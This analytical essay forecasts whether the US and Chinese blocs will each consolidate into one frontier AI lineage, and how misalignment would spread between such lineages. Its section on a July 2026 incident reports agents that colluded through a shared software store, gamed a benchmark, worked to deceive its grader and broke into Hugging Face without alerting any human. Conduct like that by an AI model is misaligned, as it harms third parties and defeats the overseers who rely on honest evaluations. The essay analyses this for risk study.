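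Since the spring, leading AI staff at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek have needed official approval to travel abroad, according to The Straits Times' *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*. China has long restricted nuclear scientists and the heads of state companies in this way, but rarely staff at private firms. Officials choose people for their importance to the country, whatever their seniority or employer. The Business Times' *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026) reported that by September some executives' spouses and children needed approval too. The restrictions don't stop researchers from moving between Chinese labs, so know-how can still spread among domestic rivals. But officials now have a list of the people they would want for a national project.

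Companies must also register a chatbot or similar service with the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator, before they offer it to the Chinese public. The regulator has registered hundreds of services since the rule took effect in August 2023. Registration mainly controls the content of models' answers. It could remove a lineage only if the regulator refused to register a developer's services for long enough to ruin its domestic business.

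### What the labs would gain by pooling chips

Chips cost Chinese labs far more than they cost American ones. 智东西's *刚刚，梁文锋千亿融资细节曝光* (2026) reported that the price of a server with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips rose in four months from about 15 million to 19 million yuan, more than five times the price in most countries. If DeepSeek spent all 105.5 billion yuan of its latest funding round on these servers, it would get about 44,000 chips, compared with more than 220,000 abroad.

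China also divides a small amount of compute among many companies. By Segal's figures, if six American developers shared their country's compute equally, each would have 12.5 percent of the world total, while each of four Chinese developers would have less than 4 percent. A merged Chinese project would have slightly more than any one American developer. The real shares are unequal, and much of the compute is used to serve customers, but an official who worried about falling behind could still find this a persuasive reason to merge the labs.

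The gain in capability would be smaller. On IFP's figures, four equal labs would gain about six and a half months by combining their chips, almost all of the seven months by which Chinese models have trailed on average. But labs that distil American models would gain only about three months, because distillation has already given them the rest of that gain. They would also lose the benefit of four teams trying different ideas.

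The pressure on Chinese labs to pool their compute will probably grow. According to Exame, China's industry ministry aims for 9,800 exaflops of AI computing capacity by 2030, up from 2,180 in June 2026. (An exaflop is a billion billion calculations a second.) That target implies growth of about 40 percent a year, while the compute used in the world's largest training run grows 4.6-fold a year on Epoch's trend. If both rates held for two years, matching the largest run would take more than ten times the share of China's compute that it takes now. A country with enough compute for several frontier runs today might then have enough for only one. China may well exceed the target, though, since its capacity rose 177 percent in the year to June.

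So far Beijing has responded to the shortage by connecting data centres and leaving the labs separate. *China drafts a $295bn AI data-centre plan to shut out Nvidia* (Constantin, 2026) describes a draft five-year plan for a national network that would use 80 percent domestic technology. In July officials presented a plan to link the country's computing resources into one grid and run it as a public utility, according to *National computing grid to become 'public utility'* (Zhang, 2026). The Communist Party's Central Committee and the State Council, China's cabinet, issued guidelines for an integrated network in October.

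The network could eventually let the state combine distant chips for one training run. Ginger River Review's *China's Plan for a "High-Speed Rail" of Computing Power* summarises an article by the network scientist Liu Yunjie, who cites tests in which AI training across sites 2,000 kilometres apart reached 98 percent of the efficiency of a single site. It isn't clear that this would hold for a frontier model, which needs far more chips.

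Labs could share a network and still train separate models. Four labs could take turns, each using all the chips for three months a year. Each would do the same total computation as it would with a quarter of the chips all year, so taking turns wouldn't relieve the shortage. But it would make consolidation much easier, because whoever scheduled the network could later give one lab all the time.

### Could Beijing order a merger?

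In 2015 the state merged its two big train makers, CNR and CSR, into CRRC. The two had been undercutting each other in bids for foreign contracts. Both were publicly listed but controlled by the state, and the merger took only about five months from announcement to completion.

Merging AI labs would be harder because the state doesn't own them. DeepSeek belongs mostly to its founder, Liang Wenfeng, and Alibaba and Tencent have many foreign shareholders. Still, private ownership gives less protection in China than in the United States. When Meta bought Manus, an AI company that had moved from China to Singapore, Beijing made Meta unwind the $2 billion deal. The Straits Times cites a Financial Times report that the authorities barred two of Manus's co-founders from leaving the country during their investigation. A founder who saw this would probably not fight an order to merge.

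Even after a merger, the labs could take years to combine their lineages. When China's Fuxing high-speed train entered service in 2017, two years after CNR and CSR merged into CRRC, it came in two versions, one from a former CNR factory and one from a former CSR factory. A merged AI company could likewise keep developing two model families, particularly if neither team wanted to abandon its own work.

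Chinese leaders also have a doctrine that could justify a merger, usually translated as concentrating resources to accomplish major undertakings. Its most celebrated example is the programme that built China's atomic bomb, hydrogen bomb and first satellite. Xi Jinping has revived the approach for technologies such as advanced chips. But the bomb programme had one customer and a goal that other countries had already achieved, whereas AI has millions of customers and nobody knows which line of research will work best. The doctrine fits AI better if the first system able to improve itself would settle the contest, because one success would then be enough.

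An American project might persuade Beijing that this was the situation and, as Forethought expects, prompt it to centralise too. But no such project exists at the end of 2026. Beijing could also merge its labs without an American example, as it does in *AI 2027*.

### Why several labs may suit the government better

Yu (2026), in *China's Approach to AI*, calls the present arrangement "managed pluralism". The state provides energy, data centres, domestic chips and trained people, then invites companies to compete. She takes the idea from an official slogan, "The government builds the stage, enterprises put on the show". The term describes 2026 well, but the government can also end the competition it manages.

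The chip industry is a useful test of whether scarcity leads Beijing to merge companies, because chips are where China is weakest and a merger would be easiest to justify. Instead, as Yu describes, the government protects several chip designers, including Huawei, Cambricon, Moore Threads and Biren, through procurement rules, tax breaks and informal guidance to buy less from Nvidia. If the chip shortage hasn't led Beijing to merge the designers, it is less likely to lead it to merge the AI labs.

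Local governments have their own reasons to keep several labs. They compete to attract talent and invest in the industries that the central government favours. The city of Beijing has drawn Moonshot, Z.ai and $14 billion in funding, according to DIGITIMES's *Beijing's AI 'golden circle' draws Moonshot, Z.ai, US$14B in funding* (2026). DeepSeek and Alibaba are in Hangzhou, Tencent is in Shenzhen, and MiniMax is in Shanghai. A merger would probably favour one of these cities. The others would lose jobs and tax revenue, and their officials would lose a success to show their superiors. The central government can overrule local governments, but it relies on them for much of the money and land that the industry uses.

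Beijing's record of picking winners should also make it cautious about merging the labs. In 2017 the science ministry named Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and the speech-recognition company iFlytek as a national AI team, and gave each a field to lead. Moonshot and DeepSeek were founded in 2023. If the state had merged the industry around its 2017 choices, China might have neither of them today.

Open-weight releases, often with papers explaining the methods, help new entrants as well as developers that have fallen behind. The retailer JD.com is developing its own JoyAI models, and Global Times' *Chinese firms plan to build 100,000-GPU AI cluster* reported that its cloud division plans a cluster of 100,000 domestic GPUs with Moore Threads. A merger would leave only one Chinese lineage if it included these developers, or at least took their chips.

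National policy also puts more emphasis on using AI than on building the most capable model. The State Council's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 aims for more than 90 percent adoption of AI agents and smart devices by 2030. That requires cheap, reliable models for factories, hospitals and offices, which several competing suppliers can provide. *Early Chinese Language Media Coverage of the AI 2027 Report* cites a ChinaTalk debate from early 2025 that favoured the view that private companies drove development, officials concentrated on practical applications, and China had no equivalent of the Manhattan Project.

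That debate is now old, and the travel restrictions suggest that officials have since come to see AI researchers as more important to national security. A policy of widespread use also doesn't rule out a secret project. If such a project trained its own model, it would at first add a lineage. It would remove the others only if it took their chips or staff.

Xi may be less fond of competition than managed pluralism implies. On a visit to Inner Mongolia in October, he warned the local computing industry against disorderly expansion and "involution-style" competition, according to Ginger River Review. "Involution" is a Chinese term for rivalry that exhausts competitors without benefiting anyone. If officials extended this complaint to AI models, they might press the weakest developers to merge or close, without necessarily affecting the three or four leading companies.

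### Is DeepSeek a national champion?

If Beijing wanted to build a national lab around one company, DeepSeek would be an obvious candidate. Its second funding round raised about 105.5 billion yuan ($15.8 billion) and valued the company at 615.5 billion yuan. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026) described the round as the largest venture financing ever for a Chinese AI company.

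The table lists the main backers, with amounts in billions of yuan. The June-round figures come mostly from 郑 (2026), *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？*, and the autumn-round figures from 智东西 and Yicai Global.

| Backer | June round | Autumn round |
|---|---|---|
| Liang Wenfeng, founder | 20 | none reported |
| Tencent | 10 | 10 |
| CATL, a battery maker, and affiliates | 5 | 10 |
| Monolith, a venture fund | 3 | 7.5 |
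| China Mobile, state-owned | none reported | 8 |
| Citic Securities, state-owned | none reported | 8 |
| National AI fund | 1 | 1 |
| **Total, including others** | **51** | **105.5** |
| **Share from state investors** | **2%** | **27%** |

State investors' share therefore rose sharply within a few months, to about 19 percent of the money from both rounds. The chipmakers SMIC and CXMT also invested, which might help DeepSeek get hardware.

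But the state has bought very little control. Investors in the autumn round invested through a partnership that Liang controls and received no votes. The June round worked the same way for everyone except the national AI fund. Liang still holds about 67 percent of DeepSeek, according to IT之家's *DeepSeek 新一轮千亿级融资落地，梁文锋保留绝对控制权* (2026). Chinese company law generally requires two thirds of the votes for a merger, so he could approve or block one alone. 世界新聞網's *DeepSeek2輪融資新增31股東 新估值超6000億 再刷新中國AI業紀錄* reported that some state investors stayed out because of this structure and that DeepSeek left almost no room to negotiate.

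DeepSeek is a national champion in the sense that the state and much of Chinese industry have funded it, but it is not dominant, and nothing in the deal would make it so. Alibaba has set aside 380 billion yuan for compute and AI infrastructure, more than twice what DeepSeek raised in its two rounds combined. DeepSeek's models trailed Moonshot's on the main indexes in the autumn. Some of its backers, including Tencent and JD.com, also compete with it.

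Even without a government order, the funding could still lead to consolidation if Tencent, which has now put 20 billion yuan into DeepSeek, gave up its own models. The state may get another chance to ask for influence when DeepSeek applies to list in Shanghai, which it reportedly plans to do soon.

### What the National Data Group centralises

On 20 October the government opened the China National Data Group, a state-owned company in Xiong'an, a new city near Beijing, to develop and use data resources (Xinhua, *Chinese vice premier attends inauguration of state-owned enterprise focused on data*, 2026). It is the 100th company that the central government administers directly, and it answers to the same commission that owned the two train makers (Global Times, *China establishes National Data Group in Xiong'an*, 2026).

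The Group is meant to collect data that different industries and regions now hold separately, then process it for sale or sharing. Newspim's *中 데이터 개발 전담 중앙 국유기업 출범* (2026) gives the example of city traffic data, which could help a navigation company predict congestion or a carmaker train self-driving software. The National Data Administration, set up in 2023, still makes the rules. Beijing, Shanghai and several provinces already have data groups, so the new company will have to work with local rivals.

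None of the Group's announced tasks involves training general-purpose models or managing the labs' chips and researchers. The labs keep control of these, along with the data they gather from their own users. The government has not yet disclosed how companies will get access to the Group's data, as *Китай создал государственную компанию для развития ИИ и управления национальными данными* (2026) noted. Equal access would help smaller developers, while exclusive access would quietly favour one lab. Even equal access would make the lineages somewhat less independent, because more of them would train on the same data.

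A central state company would be a natural legal form for a merged national lab. Beijing has now used that form for data, which ministries and provinces had failed to share, but has left model development to companies that were already doing well. This is modest evidence that Beijing centralises where it sees fragmentation as the problem, and it doesn't yet seem to see having several labs as a problem.

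### What would show a change of course

The evidence from 2026 favours several Chinese lineages for as long as Beijing treats AI mainly as a technology for the whole economy. The strongest argument for consolidation is about the future, when training runs may be too large for China to afford more than one and officials may believe that the leading system will decide the contest with America. Both conditions could hold within a couple of years, and Beijing could then act quickly. Six developments would suggest that it had started:

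| Development | Why it would matter | Ordinary explanation to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| One developer gets most chip approvals for several months | Its rivals would run short of compute | It placed the largest orders |
| The leading labs all stop publishing weights within a few weeks | Separate companies rarely do this without an order | They all need more revenue from closed models |
| Rival labs release models built on one base model | Their lineages have already merged | A weaker lab is saving money |
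| Senior researchers from several labs move to one site | A joint project needs them together | One lab is paying more |
| State investors in DeepSeek gain votes | The state could then push for a merger | A stock exchange required it |
| Tencent or JD.com stops training its own models | DeepSeek's backers are settling on one lineage | Their own models were poor |

A shared base model would be the clearest sign of consolidation, because it would mean that lineages had merged even if the companies remained legally separate. It would also come late, and chip approvals would probably change earlier, but outsiders learn about those mainly from leaks.

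Censorship might be an earlier clue. *Early Chinese Language Media Coverage of the AI 2027 Report* found that the scenario's website remained accessible in China without special software, although much of the Chinese coverage left out the parts about China. It suggests that if Beijing made advanced AI a security priority, censors would block foreign forecasts more consistently and officials would develop a standard message about the subject. The signal is weak because censors may have ignored articles that few people read, but outsiders can check it weekly without access to the labs.

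## How likely is it that both sides consolidate?

It is unlikely that each bloc will have exactly one frontier lineage when AI becomes transformative. The chance is perhaps 5 percent, although a reader could defend anything from 1 to 25 percent. No forecasting platform or expert survey seems to have asked the question directly, so the estimate has to come from multiplying three probabilities:

- The US-led bloc has one dominant lineage when AI becomes transformative.
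- The China-led bloc does too, given that the US-led bloc does.
- No third lineage is still at the frontier, given the other two.

The inputs in this table are illustrations and do not come from any dataset.

| Set of inputs | US-led bloc | China-led bloc | No third lineage | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.05 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1% |
| Middle | 0.15 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 6% |
| High | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 25% |

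The low set assumes that Washington carries on as it did in 2026, with contracts and export orders but no mergers. The middle set allows for an emergency that changes its mind, and the high set treats such an emergency as fairly likely. The American input matters most, as becomes clear when one input at a time moves from its middle value to its low or high value:

| Input that changes | Result at its low value | Result at its high value |
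|---|---|---|
| US-led bloc | 2% | 16% |
| China-led bloc | 4% | 8% |
| No third lineage | 5% | 7% |

Weighting the low set at 50 percent, the middle set at 40 percent and the high set at 10 percent gives an overall probability of about 5 percent. Almost half of that comes from the high set, so people who disagree about the overall probability probably disagree about how likely a national emergency over AI is.

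### Evidence for the American input

The most careful forecast of American state involvement is in Anderson-Samways and Delaney's *The US Government's Role in Advanced AI Development*. Six professional forecasters and five experts on American AI policy gave a 34 percent chance that a government-led project would build the first AI that speeds up AI research tenfold, assuming that an American developer builds it first and does so by 2035. A project counted as government-led if officials decided when training started and stopped and the government acquired the finished model.

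A government-led project could leave several other lineages running, so 34 percent is too high an estimate of the chance that only one American lineage remains. The table breaks the forecast into the group's five scenarios and adds my own guess at how likely each is to leave only one.

| Scenario | Group's forecast | Guess: leaves one lineage | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government-led consortium of labs | 14% | 50% | 7.0% |
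| One private contractor | 9% | 20% | 1.8% |
| Government laboratory | 4% | 30% | 1.2% |
| Company nationalised partway through | 4% | 30% | 1.2% |
| One company compelled by law | 3% | 10% | 0.3% |
| **Total** | **34%** | | **11.5%** |

The consortium gets only 50 percent because the definition covers any project with two or more labs, including one in which each lab trains its own model. Four participants expected the government to prefer a consortium because it wouldn't want to pick a winner. A single contractor would leave its competitors in business, although one participant thought their staff might move to the contractor.

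Adding three or four percentage points for the chance that one company becomes dominant without government help gives roughly 0.15, the middle value. Those points raise the probability of the structure the forecast describes, but not the probability that states would cause it.

The workshop's 34 percent estimate is very uncertain. Anderson-Samways and Delaney report an average 90 percent interval of 11 to 61 percent, and the discussion barely changed anyone's mind. Their report is undated but cites *AI 2027*, so it appeared in April 2025 or later. It seems to predate Washington's dispute with Anthropic. That dispute didn't lead to any attempt at a merger, which is a reason to lower the estimate a little.

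### Could a third lineage survive?

The third input is high in every set because any lineage within a year of its bloc's leader would already have prevented dominance. That leaves developers outside both blocs, and developers inside a bloc that trail its leader by more than a year but are within eighteen months of the world's best model.

New American companies are the most likely source of another frontier lineage. FutureSearch's *The Neolabs Are a Bet Against Superintelligence* forecasts when each of six well-funded start-ups will have a frontier model, defined as one that ranks in the top five on a recognised index or that independent experts judge to be as good. Safe Superintelligence has the earliest median, April 2031, with a range from November 2027 to July 2039. The medians for Reflection and Thinking Machines are October 2031 and January 2032, and those for the other three are between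 2036 and 2039.

These dates suggest that newcomers will usually arrive too late if today's leaders keep competing. If Washington merged the leaders, researchers who didn't want to work on a state project would need to work elsewhere. Safe Superintelligence releases no models, so it could reach the frontier without appearing on a public index. But Washington could probably stop these companies by talking to their suppliers. Safe Superintelligence depends on priority access to Nvidia's chips, and Reflection rents its computing power under a lease that either side can end with 90 days' notice.

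### Why the two governments' decisions are linked

Suppose the American labs have a 15 percent chance of merging into one, as in the middle set, and Beijing has a 50 percent chance of merging its own labs if that happens and a 20 percent chance if it doesn't. Beijing's overall chance is then about 25 percent. The chance of both mergers is 7.5 percent, compared with about 3.7 percent if the two decisions were independent.

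One reason for a link is imitation. Forethought expects a Western merger to prompt a Chinese one, and a rumour of a merger might be enough. In a paper on preventing attacks on AI projects, Karl Mueller argues that stability depends on what leaders believe about a rival's technology, even if they are wrong (in Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, 2025). The same seems true of mergers, since Beijing could pool its labs in response to an American project that doesn't exist. Anderson-Samways and Delaney worry that confident predictions of a government project could be self-fulfilling in this way. Beijing already has some grounds for suspicion, because in 2024 a commission that advises Congress called for a Manhattan Project for AI.

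The two governments might also react to the same event. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* argues that total state control in either country depends on how its leaders see the risks and on leaps in capability. If an AI system shut down a power grid, officials in both capitals would have a reason to take over their labs at the same time, even if neither government was responding to the other.

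The link is weaker if one side merges because it is behind. A government short of chips has a strong reason to pool them, as Beijing does in *AI 2027*, but its rival is then ahead and can wait. Three workshop participants thought an American state project would become more likely if China seemed close to matching or overtaking the United States. A Chinese merger would therefore prompt an American one mainly if it helped China catch up, and by the time Washington could tell, it might have little time left for its own merger.

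An American merger could also leave China behind the frontier. If the merged project stopped selling its models, Chinese labs would lose the outputs they distil, and automated research in America could then widen the gap beyond the eighteen-month limit.

### Short timelines cut both ways

Even if AI labs merged legally within five months, as China's train makers did, they would still have to train at least one new generation of models together, and the test for dominance adds six months. A reasonable guess is that it would take a year and a half to get from the decision to a confirmed single lineage, although a government could be faster if it shut down the trailing labs.

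On 26 October 2026, the median forecast on Metaculus, a website that pools its users' forecasts, was that the first general AI system would arrive in November 2030, with half of the probability between March 2028 and October 2036. These dates are a useful guide to when transformative AI might arrive, though it isn't the same as general AI. If transformative AI arrived in March 2028, Washington would have had to decide on a merger by September 2026, which has already passed. If it arrived in November 2030, the deadline would be about May 2029, early in the next president's term.

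Fast progress would also frighten officials into acting. Five of the eleven workshop participants thought Washington would be more likely to compel a company by law if a military adversary developed very advanced AI. But four thought the government would move too slowly if the tenfold speed-up came within several years, and three expected the government to acquire such a system only after a company had built one. A takeover at that point might well lead to one lineage per bloc, but this would happen after AI had become transformative, so the forecast would still be wrong.

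Long timelines would give both governments plenty of time to merge their labs, and rising costs would strengthen the case for doing so, but new competitors would also have longer to catch up and a merged project would have longer to split. The most favourable period for the forecast is probably around 2029 to 2032, when governments would still have time to act and AI may already be alarming.

### What happened with bombs, rockets and defence contractors

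The United States designed its first nuclear weapons at one laboratory, Los Alamos, which opened in 1943. It added a second at Livermore in 1952, three years after the first Soviet test, because Edward Teller and others thought Los Alamos was moving too slowly on the hydrogen bomb. The Soviet Union opened its first weapons laboratory in 1946 and its second, Chelyabinsk-70, in 1955. The arms race gave both governments a reason to want competing laboratories, even though secrecy and scarce expertise favoured only one.

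This is stronger evidence against a lasting arrangement of one lineage per bloc than against the forecast, which concerns a particular moment. From 1946 to 1952, each superpower had exactly one weapons laboratory. If AI became transformative during a similar period, the forecast would be right even if both governments later abandoned the arrangement.

China built its own bomb with far fewer resources than the United States and kept a single organisation for designing warheads, now called the China Academy of Engineering Physics. The American programme had enough resources to support two laboratories. China's programme is the better precedent for Beijing's decision about AI, because a shortage of chips puts China in a similar position today.

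The US defence industry consolidated after the Cold War, but not into a single company. The Pentagon encouraged its suppliers to merge, and the number of aerospace and defence prime contractors fell from 51 in the 1990s to five. When Lockheed Martin tried to buy Northrop Grumman, the Justice Department sued in 1998 to stop the deal, and the companies abandoned it. The government wanted fewer suppliers, but it still wanted them to bid against each other.

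Some individual products did end up with a single supplier. In 2006 Boeing and Lockheed Martin merged their businesses for launching government satellites, with the Pentagon's support. The merged company, United Launch Alliance, was the only one that could compete for most American military launches until SpaceX was certified in 2015. Like China's merged train maker, it kept two product lines, flying both Atlas and Delta rockets for more than a decade. A newcomer could also end a merged AI lab's monopoly.

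Anderson-Samways and Delaney compiled a broader set of 35 American technologies. The government led 78 percent of the projects that cost more than 0.1 percent of GDP, but only 23 percent of past AI developments. Weighting their five categories equally gives a 59 percent chance of a government-led AI project, well above the participants' 34 percent. None of the 35 cases involved a company being nationalised partway through, and the most common forms of government leadership were consortia and contracts.

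One reason to give the AI cases more weight than the megaprojects is that private companies already pay for frontier AI, whereas the government paid for the Manhattan Project. Segal puts the US government's nondefence spending on AI research at about $3.3 billion in the 2025 fiscal year, compared with more than $109 billion of private investment in 2024. Officials can therefore get powerful AI without funding a project, so the precedent of several contractors is more relevant than that of one weapons laboratory.

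### What existing forecasts say

The closest forecasts concern government control, mergers or the number of labs in one country. Many come from Metaculus or from Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money. The Manifold question that comes closest to covering both countries is *[Carlini questions] US or China has created a public AI "Manhattan Project*, which counts a forced merger of labs as such a project. But a project in either country would be enough for a yes.

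For the number of developers, dschwarz, PeterWildeford and will_aldred (2023) asked Metaculus users *How many Frontier AI labs will there be on Dec 31, 2025?* CoinRithm's *Will a top US AI lab be nationalized by 2030?* reproduces a Manifold market. The table gives each forecast's date because some are more than a year old.

| Question | Source and date | Answer | Why it doesn't fit |
|---|---|---|---|
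| Will a government project develop the first AGI? | Metaculus, 26 October 2026 | 11% | Rival lineages could survive |
| When will a Manhattan or Apollo project towards AGI start? | Metaculus, 26 October 2026 | Median of February 2028 | Starting a project doesn't close other labs |
| Will the US government control any US AI company or project before 2029? | Metaculus, 4 June 2026 | 23% | Control of one company leaves the others |
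| Will a top US lab be nationalised by 2030? | CoinRithm, 19 June 2026 | 65% | Same problem |
| Will any two top AI labs merge by the end of 2027? | Manifold, October 2025 | 47% | Several would remain |
| How many frontier labs at the end of 2025? | dschwarz and colleagues, November 2025 | 6 | Says nothing about later years |
| Will Washington require security clearances for top researchers at OpenAI, DeepMind or Anthropic before 2028? | Metaculus, June 2026 | 44% | Doesn't reduce the number of lineages |

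The Metaculus forecasts of 11 and 44 percent are consistent with each other. They suggest that forecasters expect much tighter security at private labs and think it much less likely that a state project wins the race. This scenario is closer to soft nationalization than to a merger.

The 65 percent on Manifold is weak contrary evidence, because only 39 people had taken part and the figure dates from a week after the June export order against Anthropic. The market had stood at 42 percent in January 2025. Nationalisation could also leave several lineages in place. Schneier on Security's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* proposes turning the two companies into national laboratories if investors abandon them, which could preserve both model families.

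The Manhattan Project question has a similar weakness. The median forecast for *When (if ever) will a Manhattan/Apollo project toward AGI be launched?* (Anthony, 2020) moved from November 2027 in October 2025 to February 2028 in October 2026. The later forecast still had about a quarter of its probability on dates before 10 July 2026, which had passed without the question being resolved, so some of the individual forecasts must have been out of date. The median date is also more than two years before the Metaculus forecast for general AI, so the 11 percent implies that a state project would probably start in time and still lose to private companies.

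### Dated indicators

| Date | What to watch | Should raise the estimate | Should lower it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 February 2027 | Super Intelligence Force's recommendations | A joint project, or most chips for one developer | Audits and incident reports for separate companies |
| Early 2027 | Launch of the Standards Authority | Members agree to pool compute or share weights | Members only test and audit one another's models |
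| March 2027 | China's annual legislative session | Funding for one national frontier model | More support for competing developers |
| Autumn 2027 | The Communist Party's next congress | Leaders put AI research under a central command | The emphasis stays on using AI across the economy |
| End of 2027 | Epoch AI's index | A Chinese model leads for more than a month | American models stay ahead and several labs remain close |
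| End of 2028 | Safe Superintelligence, Reflection and Thinking Machines | All three are still far from the frontier | One is within a year of the leader |
| January 2029 | The next US president takes office | The new president wants a national project | The new president favours competition and antitrust enforcement |

The Washington indicators deserve the most attention because the American input affects the estimate most. If the President announced a single national project, that input might rise from 0.15 to about 0.7, allowing for delays, lawsuits and separate teams inside the project. With the other middle values unchanged, the estimate would rise from 6 to 28 percent. If Beijing merged its labs first, the chance of an American merger would be about 31 percent, using the probabilities in the example above, and the estimate would rise to about 24 percent.

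## How would misalignment spread, and be noticed, with only two lineages?

Two lineages are less likely than many to include a misaligned one, but a flaw in either would reach a whole bloc at once, and fewer people would be in a position to notice it. How much this matters depends mostly on whether lineages tend to go wrong for the same reasons. If they do, extra lineages protect less than they seem to.

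### A flaw that every institution shares

Every copy of a model has the same flaws, so the number of lineages affects how far one flaw can reach. In a bloc with six lineages, the army might use one company's models, the tax office another's and the banks a third's. A flaw in one lineage would cause trouble for the institutions using it, but the others could carry on. With one lineage, all these institutions would depend on the same weights or on versions adapted from them.

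Ordinary software already has this problem. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and disrupted airlines, banks and hospitals on the same day. The crashes were obvious, and engineers traced them to the update within hours, but a misaligned model might work well for a long time and go wrong only in conditions that nobody had tested.

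A shared flaw would probably do the most damage in AI research. A bloc's only lineage would write much of the code for its successor, generate some of the training data and grade many of the tests. The flaw could then pass into the next generation, and the models used to check for it would have it too.

### The Hugging Face incident

The best evidence on how copies of one developer's AI behave together comes from July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The fullest account of their behaviour is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI reading the agents' messages and reasoning.

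OpenAI had been running the benchmark ExploitGym, in which an agent must break into a program through one specified vulnerability and retrieve a hidden string, the flag. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each supposed to work alone. Some tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that 93 percent of the tasks agents discussed with each other were among those 198.

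Agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat. On 8 July one of them noticed it could create folders in a software store that all the agents used, and asked for help by writing messages in the folder names. More than 50 agents were posting there within hours, and about 1,200 had joined by 13 July.

The agents soon worked out how to calculate the flags without doing the tasks. But after reading the benchmark's paper, they concluded that an automated grader would check their records for how they had obtained the flags. Hundreds of them then worked on ways to deceive the grader. About 700 agents attacked Hugging Face, mainly hoping to find out how the grader worked. Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90 percent joined it.

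Some of this looks like the effect of running many copies of similar models. Agents often understood messages that seemed too terse for an outsider to follow, and METR suggests this was because they were instances of the same or similar models working on similar tasks. They also made the same mistake of spending days trying to defeat a check that OpenAI wasn't running. They could have passed by submitting the flags they had calculated.

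Many agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, and one refused to take part. But METR searched about 1,300 transcripts and found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none did. One agent wrote in its reasoning, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." If the agents had been 1,200 human contractors, someone would probably have told a manager.

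The incident is weaker evidence about how a whole lineage would behave in ordinary use. The agents were trying to pass a test and showed no sign of wanting power for its own sake. Most of the tens of thousands of agents never joined the message board, and those that did had mostly been given tasks that may have had no solution. CyberScoop reported that about 95 percent of the attackers were copies of an internal research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. OpenAI calls the incident an "outlier scenario". In its later tests, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold when they ran with ChatGPT's instructions and software. OpenAI has an interest in that result, but it suggests that a flaw can be present in every copy and appear in only a few settings.

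It is also unclear how much of the cooperation in the incident came from shared weights, because there was no comparison group of agents from several developers. About 5 percent of the attackers were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a different, publicly available OpenAI model. METR reports that agents from other companies have also improvised message boards, so a mixed group might have cooperated too.

OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents earlier. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert about agents using an improvised message board, but on-call staff let the evaluation continue, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. On 4 July the agents' traffic caused an outage. OpenAI paused some evaluations, replaced the software store and restarted three days later. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI contacted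 Hugging Face the next day as a customer worried about its own data. It connected its agents to the attack only on 20 July.

OpenAI then shut down the internal model and its derivatives within about a week, apart from one little-used version that it found a few days later. It could do this because only a few of its staff used the model. A government whose army, ministries and power companies all ran on one lineage would find that lineage much harder to switch off. It could fall back on older models from the same family, but those might have the same flaw.

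### How the number of lineages changes the odds

The earlier one-in-five example assumed that lineages go wrong independently. If we keep that assumption but give each lineage a 0.3 chance of being misaligned, again for illustration, the chance that at least one of *n* lineages is misaligned is 1 − 0.7^n, and the chance that all are is 0.3^n.

Common-cause misalignment occurs when several systems go wrong at once because they share a method, data or ancestor. Suppose there is a 0.2 chance that a common cause makes every lineage misaligned. To keep the average chance of misalignment at 0.3, each lineage must have a 0.125 chance of being misaligned when that cause is absent, since 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125 = 0.3.

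| | Two, independent | Six, independent | Two, common cause | Six, common cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least one is misaligned | 51% | 88% | 39% | 64% |
| All are misaligned | 9% | under 0.1% | 21% | 20% |
| A second is misaligned, if one is known to be | 30% | 30% | 71% | 71% |

If a single misaligned lineage could cause a catastrophe whatever the others did, the top row is the relevant one, and two lineages are safer than six. For example, a misaligned AI could help release an engineered virus, and an aligned rival might only find out afterwards.

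The middle row matters if an aligned lineage could expose a misaligned one or help people defend against it. Six independent lineages are over a hundred times less likely than two to all be misaligned. When the common cause is included, this advantage nearly disappears, because almost all the remaining risk comes from the event that affects every lineage.

A government will also care whether its own bloc has an aligned lineage. If the bloc has only one lineage, there is a 30 percent chance that it has no aligned one. With three, that chance is 2.7 percent if they are independent and 20 percent with the common cause. Going from three lineages to one would therefore raise the bloc's risk by about 10 to 27 percentage points on these numbers. If only the most capable system in the world matters, the risk that it is misaligned is 30 percent however many lineages there are.

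The bottom row matters for how people should react to a warning. If the American lineage turned out to be misaligned, the Chinese one would probably be misaligned too under the common cause, but there would be no new reason to worry about it if the two were independent.

These figures treat misalignment as all or nothing, though it comes in degrees. They also assume that a common cause would affect all six lineages as surely as it would affect two. That is probably too pessimistic, because one developer out of six might well be using a different method. Given the other assumptions, the 20 percent for six lineages is best read as an upper limit.

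### How independent would the two lineages be?

Models from different developers tend to make similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models on two public leaderboards and a CV-screening task. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. Two models choosing at random among three wrong answers would agree a third of the time.

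Models from the same developer were more alike, but the larger and more accurate models made highly correlated errors even when their developers and architectures differed. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025) also found that models' mistakes grow more similar as their capabilities increase. This trend is discouraging because the two surviving lineages would be among the most capable models in the world. But models that choose the same wrong answer in an exam don't necessarily have the same wrong goal, so these studies support a common cause only indirectly.

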